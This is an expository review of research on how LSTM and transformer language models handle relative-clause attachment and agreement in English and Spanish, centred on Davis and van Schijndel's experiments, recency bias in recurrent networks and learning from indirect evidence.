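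Meaning can also change the choice. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), people chose high attachment on 26.3 per cent of trials when general knowledge favoured the lower noun and on 65.2 per cent when it favoured the higher one, though both readings were always possible. A single percentage for a language therefore depends heavily on which sentences the researchers used. Davis and van Schijndel built their larger set of test sentences by combining nouns automatically, which produced odd phrases such as "the system of the buildings that was". People have not judged those combinations, so the human figures come from more natural sentences than the ones the models received.

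Attachment preferences are still relevant to syntax, because a model has to distinguish the two structures in some way before it can consistently prefer one for structural reasons. But the lack of a human-like preference is much weaker evidence of missing syntax than an agreement error such as "the keys to the cabinet is".

### When a number error looks like low attachment

Researchers can infer a model's attachment preference by comparing the surprisal of "was" after "the nephew of the teachers that" and after "the nephews of the teacher that", but only if the model tracks the number of both nouns equally well. If it tends to lose the number of the farther noun, the result will look like a preference for attaching to the nearer noun.

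A simple calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose a model chooses high attachment with probability q. It remembers the number of the farther noun correctly with probability h and that of the nearer noun with probability n, and it then uses the verb form that matches what it remembers. Ignoring all words except "was" and "were", the probability of "was" is

after "the nephew of the teachers that": q·h + (1 − q)(1 − n)

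after "the nephews of the teacher that": q(1 − h) + (1 − q)·n

Suppose q is 0.6, about the rate of high attachment that Cuetos and Mitchell found in Spanish. If memory for number is perfect, h and n are both 1, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The first surprisal minus the second is log₂(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.58 bits, which correctly indicates high attachment. If the model instead retains the nearer noun's number 95 per cent of the time and the farther noun's only 70 per cent, the probabilities become 0.44 and 0.56, and the difference is about +0.35 bits. The model still attaches high 60 per cent of the time, but the test indicates a preference for low attachment. With these values of q and n, the test gives this wrong result whenever h is below 0.8.

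The memory figures are invented, but Marvin and Linzen's LSTM showed this kind of weakness after object relative clauses. A tester can check for this by using the same nouns in an ordinary agreement test. In "the nephew of the teachers was divorced", the verb has to match "nephew". If a model reliably chooses "was", it has kept the number of the farther noun, and poor memory is less likely to explain a preference for low attachment in the attachment test.

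People do not always follow number either. Readers in De Pedis's first experiment gave the wrong answer 39 per cent of the time when the verb matched only the nearer noun. Their preference for the farther noun may have overridden the grammar, or they may not have noticed the verb ending. Questionnaires avoid this problem by using sentences in which both nouns have the same number and asking readers what the sentences mean. But surprisal at the verb can't distinguish the readings of such a sentence.

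Attachment is therefore harder to pass than agreement, because a network design that only learned to favour the nearest noun could succeed in English but could not reproduce the preference for high attachment in Spanish. The training text also gives it little direct correction. Failure is harder to interpret too. A model that favours low attachment in Spanish may not represent the structure, may represent it but lack the readers' preference, or may have failed to retain the first noun's grammatical number. Success would not be conclusive either, since an English network could learn to choose the nearest noun and a separately trained Spanish network could learn to choose the noun before it. Success would be more convincing if the Spanish model also moved towards high attachment with longer clauses and changed its choice when a third noun was added, as Spanish readers did.

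## The English and Spanish attachment experiment

A model trained on English that favours low attachment may have learned the preference from English, or it may just relate each verb to the nearest noun. In 2020, Davis and van Schijndel tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first used an artificial language to check that an LSTM can learn high attachment. Then they measured the preferences of models trained on English, including on sentences in which grammar excludes the nearer noun. Finally, they tested models trained on Spanish.

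### The networks

Davis and van Schijndel used five LSTMs for each language. According to their published model archive, one of the English models was the best English network from Gulordava and colleagues, which had already done well on long-distance agreement. The other four English models had the same design and training text, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each model had two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words.

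There was no established Spanish model to copy, so the researchers trained five Spanish models using the design that had worked best for Italian. It differed from the English design only in batch size, the number of text sequences a network processes between adjustments of its weights. They trained the models on 80 per cent of a 100-million-word sample of Spanish Wikipedia, about as much text as the English models had. The average perplexity was 51.8 for the English models and 40.8 for the Spanish ones. Perplexities in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but these figures give no reason to think the Spanish models were badly trained.

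Using five networks per language made the result less likely to depend on chance effects in one training run. The same concern was one of their reasons for leaving out BERT, since a single published model may not be typical of its kind and training several more would have taken a great deal of time and energy. BERT also uses later words, which makes it hard to compare with a person reading from left to right. They acknowledge that their results apply directly only to recurrent networks.

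### The sentences

The first set of sentences came from Fernández's 24 items in each language. Some nouns were missing from the models' vocabulary, so Davis and van Schijndel replaced them with similar ones. For example, "lid" became "cover", and the Spanish "sarcófago" (sarcophagus) became "ataúd" (coffin).

With only 24 items, a result might depend on the particular nouns. They therefore built a much larger set. They added the sentences from Carreiras and Clifton's 1993 experiment, which gave them 40 sentence frames such as "everybody ignored the ... of the ... that". They then took the 40 most frequent plural nouns in the training text, generated the singular forms, and put every combination of two different nouns into every frame. Forty nouns make 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. Each pair has four versions, because either noun can be the plural one and the verb can be singular or plural:

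40 frames × 1,560 pairs × 4 versions = 249,600 sentences

This total implies that each pair appeared in both orders, as in "the system of the buildings" and "the building of the systems". If "that was" fits systems better than buildings, that preference should favour high attachment in one order and low attachment in the other. The larger set therefore removes most of the influence of individual nouns, which 24 hand-written items cannot do.

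Every sentence in the larger set stopped at the verb ("was" or "were" in English, "estaba" or "estaban" in Spanish) because later words could not affect an LSTM's prediction.

### The measure, worked through

For each pair of sentences with the same verb, the score is

score = surprisal of the verb when it matches the farther noun − surprisal of the verb when it matches the nearer noun

A positive score therefore indicates a preference for low attachment and a negative score a preference for high.

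Fernández's sentence about the divorced nephew shows how this works. The probabilities below are invented, and the surprisals are in bits.

| Words before the verb | Verb | Noun it matches | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that | was | nephew (high) | 0.08 | 3.64 |
| Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephews of the teacher that | was | teacher (low) | 0.16 | 2.64 |
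| Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephews of the teacher that | were | nephews (high) | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that | were | teachers (low) | 0.15 | 2.74 |

The score for "was" is 3.64 − 2.64 = 1.00, and the score for "were" is 3.32 − 2.74 = 0.58. The average is 0.79, so this imaginary model prefers low attachment.

Using both verbs removes some unwanted influences. Let A stand for the opening with "nephew of the teachers" and B for the one with "nephews of the teacher", and let S(was | A) be the surprisal of "was" after A. Rearranging the average of the two scores gives

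½ × {[S(was | A) − S(were | A)] + [S(were | B) − S(was | B)]}

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours "were" after A, where the nearer noun is plural, and the second how strongly it favours "was" after B, where the nearer noun is singular. If the model generally favours "was", the first bracket shrinks and the second grows by the same amount, so the bias cancels out. The effect also cancels out if one opening makes both forms of the verb unlikely, perhaps because the model assigns more probability to "had". The cancellation is exact in the larger set, which contains all four versions of each item. It is only approximate in the smaller set, where half the items have a singular verb and half a plural one, but the sentences are different.

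Davis and van Schijndel do not specify the base of the logarithm in their formula for surprisal, which makes the published scores harder to interpret. If the base is 2, a score of 0.77 means that the verb is typically 1.7 times as probable when it matches the nearer noun, but if they used natural logarithms, it is 2.2 times as probable.

They also classified each pair as either "high" or "low" so that they could plot the models beside human readers. The percentages don't measure the same thing for models and readers. A model that favoured the nearer noun by a tiny margin in every pair would count as 100 per cent low, while English readers, who choose afresh on each trial, choose the nearer noun only 60 or 70 per cent of the time. The average scores are more informative about the models.

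### High attachment in an artificial language

Earlier research had found a strong recency bias in recurrent networks, so LSTMs might be unable to learn to attach high. If so, a low preference in Spanish would not show what can be learned from Spanish text. To test this, Davis and van Schijndel wrote a small artificial language with English words: 30 nouns with singular and plural forms, 14 verbs, four prepositions, two auxiliaries and "the". They trained LSTMs on sets of 120,000 different sentences, with the same settings as for English.

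Most of these sentences were fillers without a relative clause, such as "the nephew near the children was seen by the players". The rest followed a single pattern, as in "the gymnast has met the hostage of the women that was eating". The singular "was" agrees with "hostage", so the relative clause attaches high.

In the first experiment, every relative clause in the training text attached high, and the researchers increased the number of these clauses ten at a time. Twenty sentences, or 0.017 per cent of the text, were enough to produce a reliable preference for high attachment. The average score on 300 test sentences was −2.24. This means the verb was about five times as probable when it matched the farther noun if the score uses base-2 logarithms, or about nine times if it uses natural logarithms.

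In the second experiment, relative clauses made up 10 per cent of the text, or 12,000 sentences, and the share of them that attached high varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. Five networks were trained on each mixture. The networks preferred high attachment in every test sentence when at least half of the clauses in training attached high, and low attachment in every test sentence when 40 per cent or fewer did.

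An LSTM of this design can therefore learn high attachment, and an even mixture of examples is enough. The result for the even mixture is odd, though, because a network with no bias should have shown no preference, and one with a recency bias should have favored low attachment.

The filler sentences may explain this, although Davis and van Schijndel did not test the possibility. In "the nephew near the children was seen", the verb agrees with the noun before the preposition, not the one after it. Fillers made up 90 per cent of the text in the second experiment and nearly all of it in the first, so the networks saw many examples of a verb linked to the first of two nouns joined by a preposition. They could have applied the same pattern to "the hostage of the women that was", which would also help explain why 20 examples sufficed. Training networks on a version of the language whose fillers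 had no prepositional phrases in their subjects would show whether the pattern mattered.

The artificial language also gave much clearer evidence than ordinary text does, because the verb in every relative clause in the second experiment showed which noun the clause modified, whereas many real relative clauses fit either noun. The experiment therefore shows what these networks can learn under favourable conditions, but not that half is the threshold for a network trained on Wikipedia.

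### English models prefer the nearer noun

The average score was 0.77 on the larger English set, a preference for low attachment, and 0.66 on Fernández's original items. The preference was consistent across the five networks.

Both results were highly significant by the usual statistical test. Davis and van Schijndel also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The scores were more than a hundred times more probable if the models had a preference than if they had none. For the larger set, these statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. With 124,800 pairs, a standard test would find even a trivial average difference significant, and the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 40 nouns and 40 frames. The agreement between the two sets and among the five networks is better evidence that the preference is real.

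The preference was moderate. An average score of 0.77 means that the verb form matching the nearer noun typically gets 63 per cent of the probability shared by "was" and "were", or 68 per cent if the logarithms are natural, and the form matching the farther noun gets the rest. English readers choose low attachment at about the same rate in questionnaires, so someone who tested only English might reasonably conclude that the networks had learned the human preference.

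### The nearer noun ruled out by grammar

In the blocked-noun test, Davis and van Schijndel checked for a recency bias with sentences like "everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", where "was boring" can only describe the boy. The ungrammatical counterpart is "everybody ignored the boys that the girl hated that was boring", where "was" matches only "girl". A model that follows the structure should have an average score well below zero.

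The average was 1.15. The networks typically gave the ungrammatical verb two or three times the probability of the grammatical one.

This score is also higher than the 0.77 for ordinary phrases, so the models favoured the nearer noun more strongly when grammar excluded it. Distance in words doesn't explain the increase, because "girls" is one word further from the tested verb than "teachers" is in "the nephew of the teachers that was". Grammatical role may matter, since "girls" is the subject of a verb the network has just processed, whereas "boy" is the object of a clause that is already complete. English verbs agree with their subjects, so keeping track of a subject's number helps a network predict words more than keeping track of an object's does. If this is right, the "recency bias" in these sentences is partly a bias towards the latest subject.

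This test provides the strongest evidence in the experiment because it has a correct answer. It does not depend on which human task provides the baseline or on whether some Spanish clauses are pseudo-relatives. Several features of the design still limit what it can show.

The first limitation is that the comparison with humans is indirect. In Linzen and Leonard's study of subject-verb agreement, people chose the wrong verb 22.6 per cent of the time after openings like "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers" and 12.7 per cent of the time after openings like "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". In the first experiment, people made errors about 7 per cent of the time even when no noun could mislead them. Linzen and Leonard tested their networks, but not their participants, on relative clauses with their own subject, such as "that the girls hated".

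People would probably still follow the grammar more often than not. Marvin and Linzen's participants did so with sentences that do contain this type of clause, such as "the farmer that the parents love swims". But they too were judging agreement between a subject and its verb, so the size of the gap between people and networks on the blocked-noun sentences is unknown.

Stacked relative clauses, two in a row on the same noun, are also rare. A network that handles single relative clauses well might not treat the second "that" as the start of another one. After "the girls hated", "that" could begin a different kind of clause, as in "the girls hated that they had to leave", and a human reader might also hesitate. Rare constructions can be a fair test of whether a network can apply a structural rule, since a general rule should extend to them, but failure on a rare construction is weaker evidence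 that the network can't apply the rule than failure on a common one.

Another concern is that the networks may not have retained whether the farther noun was singular or plural. Davis and van Schijndel did not separately test how well the networks retain an object's number. An ordinary agreement test with the same nouns wouldn't fully settle this, because "the boy" in "the boy that the girls hated was boring" is a subject that still needs a verb. But losing the number can't explain the result by itself. A network that had lost the number of "boy" and was choosing at random would choose "was" equally often in both sentences, so its average score would be zero. To reach 1.15, a network must systematically use the number of "girls", which is irrelevant to the verb.

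The same reasoning answers most of the objection that the generated sentences are odd. The nouns came from a frequency list, so many combinations make little sense. Nonsense could push a network towards guessing, but there is no obvious reason it would make the network favour the wrong noun. Davis and van Schijndel instead cite Gulordava and colleagues' finding that networks can handle agreement even in meaningless sentences. That defence is only partly convincing, because Gulordava and colleagues' English models were much less accurate across an embedded clause when the sentences were meaningless, though still well above chance.

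The result therefore still shows a real syntactic failure in these LSTMs, at least in one rare construction. They let a noun inside one relative clause determine the verb of another clause that cannot describe that noun.

### Spanish models and their weaker preference

Given the blocked-noun result, the English models could still have learned a preference for low attachment from English and applied it too widely. Spanish can test this because its speakers prefer high attachment. If these networks learn the preference of a language's speakers, those trained on Spanish should do the same.

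On Fernández's original items, the Spanish models had no detectable preference, and the Bayes factor favoured no preference by more than three to one. On the larger set, they preferred low attachment, with an average score of 0.211. A score of this size means the verb is about 1.2 times as probable when it matches the nearer noun, whether the logarithm is natural or base 2.

Neither set of sentences produced the high preference that Davis and van Schijndel expected. The models favoured neither noun on the original items, which were closest to the sentences people had read, and showed a low preference on the larger set. The phrase "always learn English-like" in the paper's title fits the larger set better. So does van Schijndel's later description of the Spanish result. In the talk *Language Statistics won't solve Language Processing*, van Schijndel (2021) presents it simply as a low preference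 and asks why the model can't learn Spanish attachment.

Several differences between the sets could be responsible. The original nouns suit their sentences, while the larger set combines frequent nouns regardless of meaning and adds frames from another experiment. Its far greater size also makes a weak preference easier to detect. Scoring the generated nouns in Fernández's frames alone would help separate the effects of the nouns and the frames. Davis and van Schijndel's archive includes the word-by-word results, so this would not require training new networks.

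The networks look more like human readers when the two languages are compared. The average score was 0.66 in English and about zero in Spanish on the original items, and 0.77 in English and 0.211 in Spanish on the larger set. The Spanish models leaned less towards the nearer noun than the English ones did, and Spanish readers differ from English readers in the same direction. Davis and van Schijndel tested whether each average differed from zero, which was the natural test of their hypothesis, but they did not test the difference between languages.

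This shift does not necessarily show that the networks learned something about Spanish attachment. Spanish marks number on the article as well as the noun, as in "el sobrino" (the nephew) and "los sobrinos" (the nephews), while English "the" never changes. A Spanish network may therefore retain the farther noun's number better, which would lower its score even if its attachment preference matched an English network's. The blocked-noun test could have helped separate these explanations, but Davis and van Schijndel ran it only in English.

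The human preference for high attachment in Spanish is also less firm than assumed in the experiment, since Fernández's Spanish readers preferred low attachment when reading quickly. In the first reading experiment by De Pedis and colleagues, high attachment had a slight advantage at the verb, but it was no longer detectable on the next two words. If this small effect is the right comparison for surprisal at the verb, a model with a score of zero would not be far from human behaviour, although a model that preferred the nearer noun would still have the opposite preference.

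### What each hypothesis predicted

The table compares the results with three hypotheses. The first is that the networks learn syntactic structure and the attachment preferences of human readers. The second is that they favour the nearest noun in every language. The third is that the English networks learn a preference for low attachment from English and apply it even where grammar forbids it, while the Spanish networks learn a preference for high attachment from Spanish.

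| Test | Human-like syntax | Recency bias | Overlearned English preference | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, both nouns available | low | low | low | low (0.77) |
| English, nearer noun ruled out | high | low | low | low (1.15) |
| Spanish, original items | high | low | high | no preference |
| Spanish, larger set | high | low | high | low (0.211) |

The first row does not distinguish the hypotheses, so results from English alone are hard to interpret. The second row counts against human-like syntax, and the last two count against the third hypothesis as stated. Recency is the only hypothesis that predicts the direction of the result in three of the four rows.

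Recency still doesn't explain all the results. A fixed bias towards the nearest noun should have produced a low preference on the original Spanish items too, and it doesn't explain why the preference on the larger set was less than a third as strong in Spanish as in English. It also conflicts with the artificial-language result, where the networks preferred high attachment after training on an even mixture. If the networks have a recency bias, evidence in the training text can weaken or reverse it.

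The Spanish results rule out the third hypothesis only if Spanish text favours high attachment the way Spanish readers do. Davis and van Schijndel later counted clear cases in Spanish text and found that low attachment was more common. A network that overlearned the pattern in its training text could therefore prefer the nearer noun in both languages, and the experiment can't distinguish such a network from one with a recency bias.

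### The conclusion about earlier agreement tests

Davis and van Schijndel conclude that testing models on sentences with a single interpretation "overestimates their ability to comprehend abstract syntax". They are referring mainly to agreement research, and they think attachment reveals a weakness that such tests miss.

Part of this conclusion has good support. One of the five English networks was already known for doing well on agreement, and all five consistently preferred the nearer noun. So a network can be good at finding a verb's subject and still choose the wrong noun for a relative clause to describe. If a network had a single, general grasp of how phrases fit together, what it learned for the first task should have helped with the second. The result suggests that whatever these LSTMs learned about subjects did not extend to relative clauses attached to objects.

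But the blocked-noun sentences have only one interpretation, and the test compares a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, as agreement tests do. The clearest syntactic failure in the experiment therefore came from the method that Davis and van Schijndel criticise. The choice of construction made the difference. Earlier agreement tests that left out difficult structures made models look better than they were, and a tester can correct this by adding harder pairs with a single right answer. Marvin and Linzen had already done so in 2018 with object relative clauses and found much lower scores.

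The truly ambiguous sentences measure only the models' preferences, which resembled people's in English but not in Spanish. This is a good reason to distrust attachment results from English alone, but not to discount agreement results from sentences in which agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong answer.

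## Whether the low-attachment preference comes from the network or the text

A network might favour the nearer noun because its design makes it easier to link words to recent nouns than to distant ones. It should then show the same preference in any language. Alternatively, it might have learned the preference from training text in which writers attach relative clauses low more often than high. Most of Davis and van Schijndel's argument supports the first explanation, but a count they made after the main experiments supports the second.

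### Recency in altered versions of English

The idea that recurrent networks have a strong recency bias comes largely from *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019). Natural languages differ in word order, endings and much else, so a difference between an English network and a Spanish one has many possible causes. To avoid this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues took a single set of English newspaper sentences whose structure experts had marked, and used a program to rewrite them as artificial languages that differed from English in chosen respects. With subject-object-verb order, for example, "the man eats the apples" became "the man the apples eats".

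The researchers then deleted a verb from each sentence and trained LSTMs to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. These networks were classifiers that used the words on both sides of the gap, so their task and input differed from those of language models.

With the English order, the networks got the subject's number right 95.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 90.6 per cent with subject-object-verb order, as in Japanese, and to 89.5 per cent with verb-object-subject order. In both of these orders the object comes between the subject and the verb, which could make the task harder for any learner, so the drop doesn't prove that the networks have a bias.

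A second experiment tested for a bias more directly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained new networks on the same two languages after removing every sentence with a direct object. In the remaining subject-object-verb text, a network could learn either that the subject is the first main noun phrase of the clause or that it is the one nearest the verb. The two rules conflict only in sentences with an object, which were absent from the training text. The table shows the percentage of the time the networks then got the subject's number right.

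| Word order | Object differs from subject in number | Object has the same number | No object, but another noun of the opposite number intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object-verb | 60.3 | 92.8 | 79.2 |
| Verb-object-subject | 48.3 | 94.0 | 83.1 |

Ravfogel and colleagues call this strong evidence of a recency bias. The figures in the first column are low, but a network that always chose the noun phrase nearest the verb would score close to zero there. These networks chose the subject about as often as the object, so the bias is real but decided only about half of the cases. They did better on sentences like "the gap between winners and losers will grow", where the intervening nouns are inside the subject, so they were not just using the last noun they had processed.

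Clear marking in the text also overcame it. When Ravfogel and colleagues added endings that marked nouns as subjects or objects, accuracy with verb-object-subject order rose from 89.5 to 98.9 per cent.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their design is limited because they moved only subjects, objects and verbs. Adjectives, prepositions and everything else inside a phrase kept their English order. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) uses fully artificial languages instead of modified English for this kind of reason.

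Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that a language model can learn to favour recent words because they are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. Its recency bias may therefore come from its training text as well. Their experiment was meant to exclude this by removing the sentences that could have taught the networks which rule was right.

### When networks choose structure over order

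McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) used the same strategy for English questions in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*. They withheld every question whose subject contained a relative clause, because only those questions distinguish the structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) from the word-order rule (move the first auxiliary).

They compared three kinds of recurrent network: the LSTM, a simpler relative called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and an older design without gates. They trained each kind with and without attention, on two small artificial languages, from 100 random starting points, for 1,200 networks in all. Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for the structural rule. Most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. But one LSTM with attention followed the structural rule almost perfectly, and it differed from the others only in its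 random starting weights. Five networks per language, the number Davis and van Schijndel used, may be too few to reveal such exceptions.

The text also affected which auxiliary the networks chose. One artificial language used auxiliaries like "can" and "will", which never change, while the other used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject. All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement, although agreement did not directly show how to form the withheld questions.

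McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a task closer to attachment, in which networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that matches the verb to the most recent noun produces "swim". The training sentences fitted both this rule and the correct one, which matches the verb to its subject. On sentences where the rules conflict, every ordinary recurrent network that had learned the basic task overwhelmingly followed the most recent noun, with a median accuracy of 4 per cent or less. This included the GRU that had followed structure in forming questions, so its success there did not come from a general preference for structure.

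One kind of network did follow structure in both tasks. It built its representations along a tree that the researchers supplied for each sentence. With the correct trees, its median accuracy was 99 per cent on questions and 94 per cent on tense. Accuracy dropped to 5 and 7 per cent when the trees all had a single fixed shape instead.

Unambiguous training text easily overrode these defaults. When McCoy and colleagues trained ordinary GRUs on sentences that supported only agreement with the subject or only agreement with the most recent noun, the networks reached 91 per cent accuracy in both cases. The researchers also trained a GRU on the question and tense tasks together, with auxiliaries in all the sentences, and its accuracy on the ambiguous tense task rose from 4 to 99 per cent. They attribute the improvement to sentences in the question data such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which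 happen to show that the verb agrees with the farther noun.

Recurrent networks of these kinds therefore tend to use the nearest noun when their training text is consistent with more than one rule. But Spanish Wikipedia does contain evidence about attachment. Some of its relative clauses clearly attach high and others clearly attach low, so the proportion of each matters.

### How often Spanish writers attach low

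After testing the Spanish networks, Davis and van Schijndel counted relative clauses whose attachment was clear. In the Wikipedia text they had used for training, low attachment was 69 per cent more frequent than high. In AnCora, a collection of Spanish newswire, it was 21 per cent more frequent.

These figures are easier to compare with the artificial-language experiment as percentages. In Wikipedia, 169 clauses attach low for every 100 that attach high, so about 37 per cent (100/269) attach high. In newswire, 121 attach low for every 100 that attach high, so about 45 per cent (100/221) attach high.

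In the artificial language, networks preferred low attachment when 40 per cent or fewer of the training clauses attached high, and high attachment when 50 per cent or more did. In Wikipedia, the share of clauses that attach high is below 40 per cent. If the same threshold applies, the text alone would be enough to explain a low preference in Spanish, without a bias in the network. In newswire, the share is between 40 and 50 per cent, a range in which Davis and van Schijndel trained no networks.

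The shares also predict how strong the preference should be. Suppose a network's probabilities exactly match the text, so that it treats a clause as attaching high with probability h. If the network also keeps track of both nouns' number perfectly, the verb that matches the farther noun gets a share h of the probability of "estaba" and "estaban", and the verb that matches the nearer noun gets 1 − h. The surprisal score, which is positive for a low preference, is then

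score = log((1 − h) / h)

| Spanish text | Share attaching high | Expected score, base 2 | Expected score, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Newswire | 45% | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The Spanish networks, trained on Wikipedia, scored 0.211 on the larger set of sentences and about zero on Fernández's original items. Whichever logarithm base Davis and van Schijndel used, the networks favoured the nearer noun less than the text did. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong recency bias, which should have pushed the score above the text's figure.

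The comparison is rough, partly because the artificial language gave clearer evidence of attachment than Wikipedia does. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on a workshop about such research, warns that a network may learn a pattern from a synthetic language and still fail to learn it from natural text, where the decisive examples may be rare. The threshold is also less informative than it looks, because an unbiased network that matched its text would prefer low attachment if 40 per cent of the examples had high attachment, and high attachment if 60 per cent did.

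Prepositional phrases might influence a network's attachment preference, as they do people's, so Davis and van Schijndel think a network could learn a high preference even from text in which most relative clauses attach low. The share of low attachments may also differ between clear and ambiguous clauses, since whatever makes a clause's attachment clear could make one attachment more likely.

A matching count for English would be a useful check. The English networks scored 0.77 on the larger set. A network that matched its training text would produce that score if 32 to 37 per cent of English relative clauses attached high, depending on the base of the logarithm. If the true share is in that range, the text could explain the English preference too, without a recency bias, but if English writers attach high about half the time, the preference must come from something other than the text.

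The proportions in the text can't fully explain the English networks' failure on "everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring". Writers do not use "that was boring" there to describe the girls, so the networks could not have copied the error from correct English. They must have extended a pattern learned from other sentences, using word order instead of structure. The text may explain why the networks prefer low attachment, but this result suggests that they learned to prefer a nearby noun rather than a position in the tree.

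### Whether text can convey readers' preferences

Spanish speakers tend to choose high attachment when they answer questions about a sentence, but the Spanish counts show that writers more often produce low attachment. Davis and van Schijndel suggest more broadly that people's preferences differ between production and comprehension, and that text reflects only production.

Davis and van Schijndel base this on work by Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde. On their account, a writer's choices depend on syntax and on factors such as the topic. A reader's interpretation also depends on how the parts of a text relate to one another. In an invented example, "the manager dismissed the assistant of the director who was always late", a reader may take the assistant to be the one who was late, since that would explain the dismissal. Davis and van Schijndel infer that production reflects only some of the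 influences on comprehension. A model trained on text would then lack some of what it needs, and in the strongest form of the hypothesis, no amount of text would be enough. They mention a few studies that also trained models on data from human readers, with positive results.

The evidence for a general difference between writers and readers is thin for attachment. Kehler and Rohde's two papers are about pronouns. The mismatch in Spanish also depends on which human task is used for comparison, because Fernández's Spanish readers favoured low attachment when they read at speed. The counts come from encyclopedia and news articles, while the readers judged short sentences that researchers had written to be ambiguous. This difference in sentences could produce the same mismatch even if writers and readers don't generally differ.

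Treating the networks' preference as a failure is also a problem because a language model's task is to predict what writers write. If 63 per cent of comparable clauses attach low, a model that favours low attachment is doing that task correctly. Favouring low attachment would also be a reasonable way to read. If the ambiguous clauses in Wikipedia resemble the clear ones, a reader who always chose the nearer noun would be right 63 per cent of the time. A reader who chose the farther noun 60 per cent of the time, regardless of the sentence, would be right only 47 per cent. A human-like overall preference would therefore make a model worse at recovering what these writers meant, unless it also used the clues in each sentence that people use.

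People also learn language largely from what others produce. Spanish children hear speech and later read text, and nobody tells them which noun a relative clause modifies. If adult Spanish readers still prefer high attachment, they may have learned this preference from speech, which has rhythm and intonation and may contain a different share of high attachment than text does. They may instead use what they know about people and situations, or have a preference that doesn't come from language at all. Davis and van Schijndel's counts don't distinguish these possibilities, since neither collection represents what children hear.

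In connected text, a later sentence often reveals which person was divorced or late, and tracking how events explain one another may help a model predict that sentence. Some large language models, trained mostly on text, give high-attachment answers in Spanish. The observation that these LSTMs did not learn the preference from about 80 million words of Wikipedia is therefore much more secure than the claim that no model could learn it from text.

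### What models infer when examples are missing

If networks could learn only from direct examples, counting the relative clauses in their training text would be enough to predict their attachment preference. Researchers have tested more generally whether models need direct examples by removing a construction from the training text and checking whether a model still handles it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains the distinction behind these tests. Direct evidence is examples of the construction itself, and indirect evidence is other sentences from which a learner has to infer the rule.

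The 2026 study closest to attachment is about the order of words before a noun. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". People who learn an artificial language from phrases with only one modifier, such as its equivalents of "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", tend to put the adjective nearer the noun when they first combine modifiers. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested whether transformers do the same. In sentences from Wikipedia, they replaced every noun phrase that combined two of three kinds of modifier (adjectives, numerals, and demonstratives such as "these") with versions that had a single modifier. They trained transformers of three sizes on 100 million words or word pieces of this text, with five random starts for each size.

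The smallest model preferred the normal English order in 76 per cent of 150 test pairs, the middle one in 73 per cent and the largest in 70 per cent. The preference was strongest for combinations of a demonstrative and a numeral, at 94 per cent in the two smaller models. It was weakest for combinations of a demonstrative and an adjective, where people's preference is strongest.

One possible explanation is that a word goes nearer the noun if it is more strongly associated with that noun. "Fluffy", for example, occurs with a narrower range of nouns than "two" does. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld calculated these associations from the training text. The associations predicted the models' choices only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, so the models must have used something else.

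Their filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases such as "the two dogs" could remain. A model that treated "these" like "the" could have learned from such phrases to put "these" first. That would not explain why the models also preferred "two fluffy dogs" to "fluffy two dogs". Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld do not claim to have found the source of these preferences, and they tested only English.

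In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a small transformer's success on 15 kinds of minimal pair. They used English Wikipedia text from the same collection that Davis and van Schijndel used for their English networks. For each kind, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5 per cent of the text, and trained new models without them.

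Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 points across all 15 kinds of construction. The influential sentences often contained simpler, related constructions. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in a sentence with a relative clause inside the subject. The largest falls were generally in constructions that the models had barely learned even from the full training text, so some of them may reflect fragile patterns specific to the test sentences.

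Dai and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about the 37 per cent figure. If sentences without a construction can affect how a model handles it, a model's attachment preference may depend partly on sentences with no ambiguous relative clause, or no relative clause at all, and a count of clear cases does not measure their influence.

Indirect evidence also has limits. According to Dai and colleagues, the 2024 study mentioned above found only weak generalisation. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters on the expression "let alone", as in "I can't walk, let alone run". The models generalised to its form but not its meaning. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent on a test of the meaning. So a small model's failure to learn an interpretation does not show that text lacks the necessary information, although GPT-4.1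 differs from the small models in more than the amount of text it was trained on.

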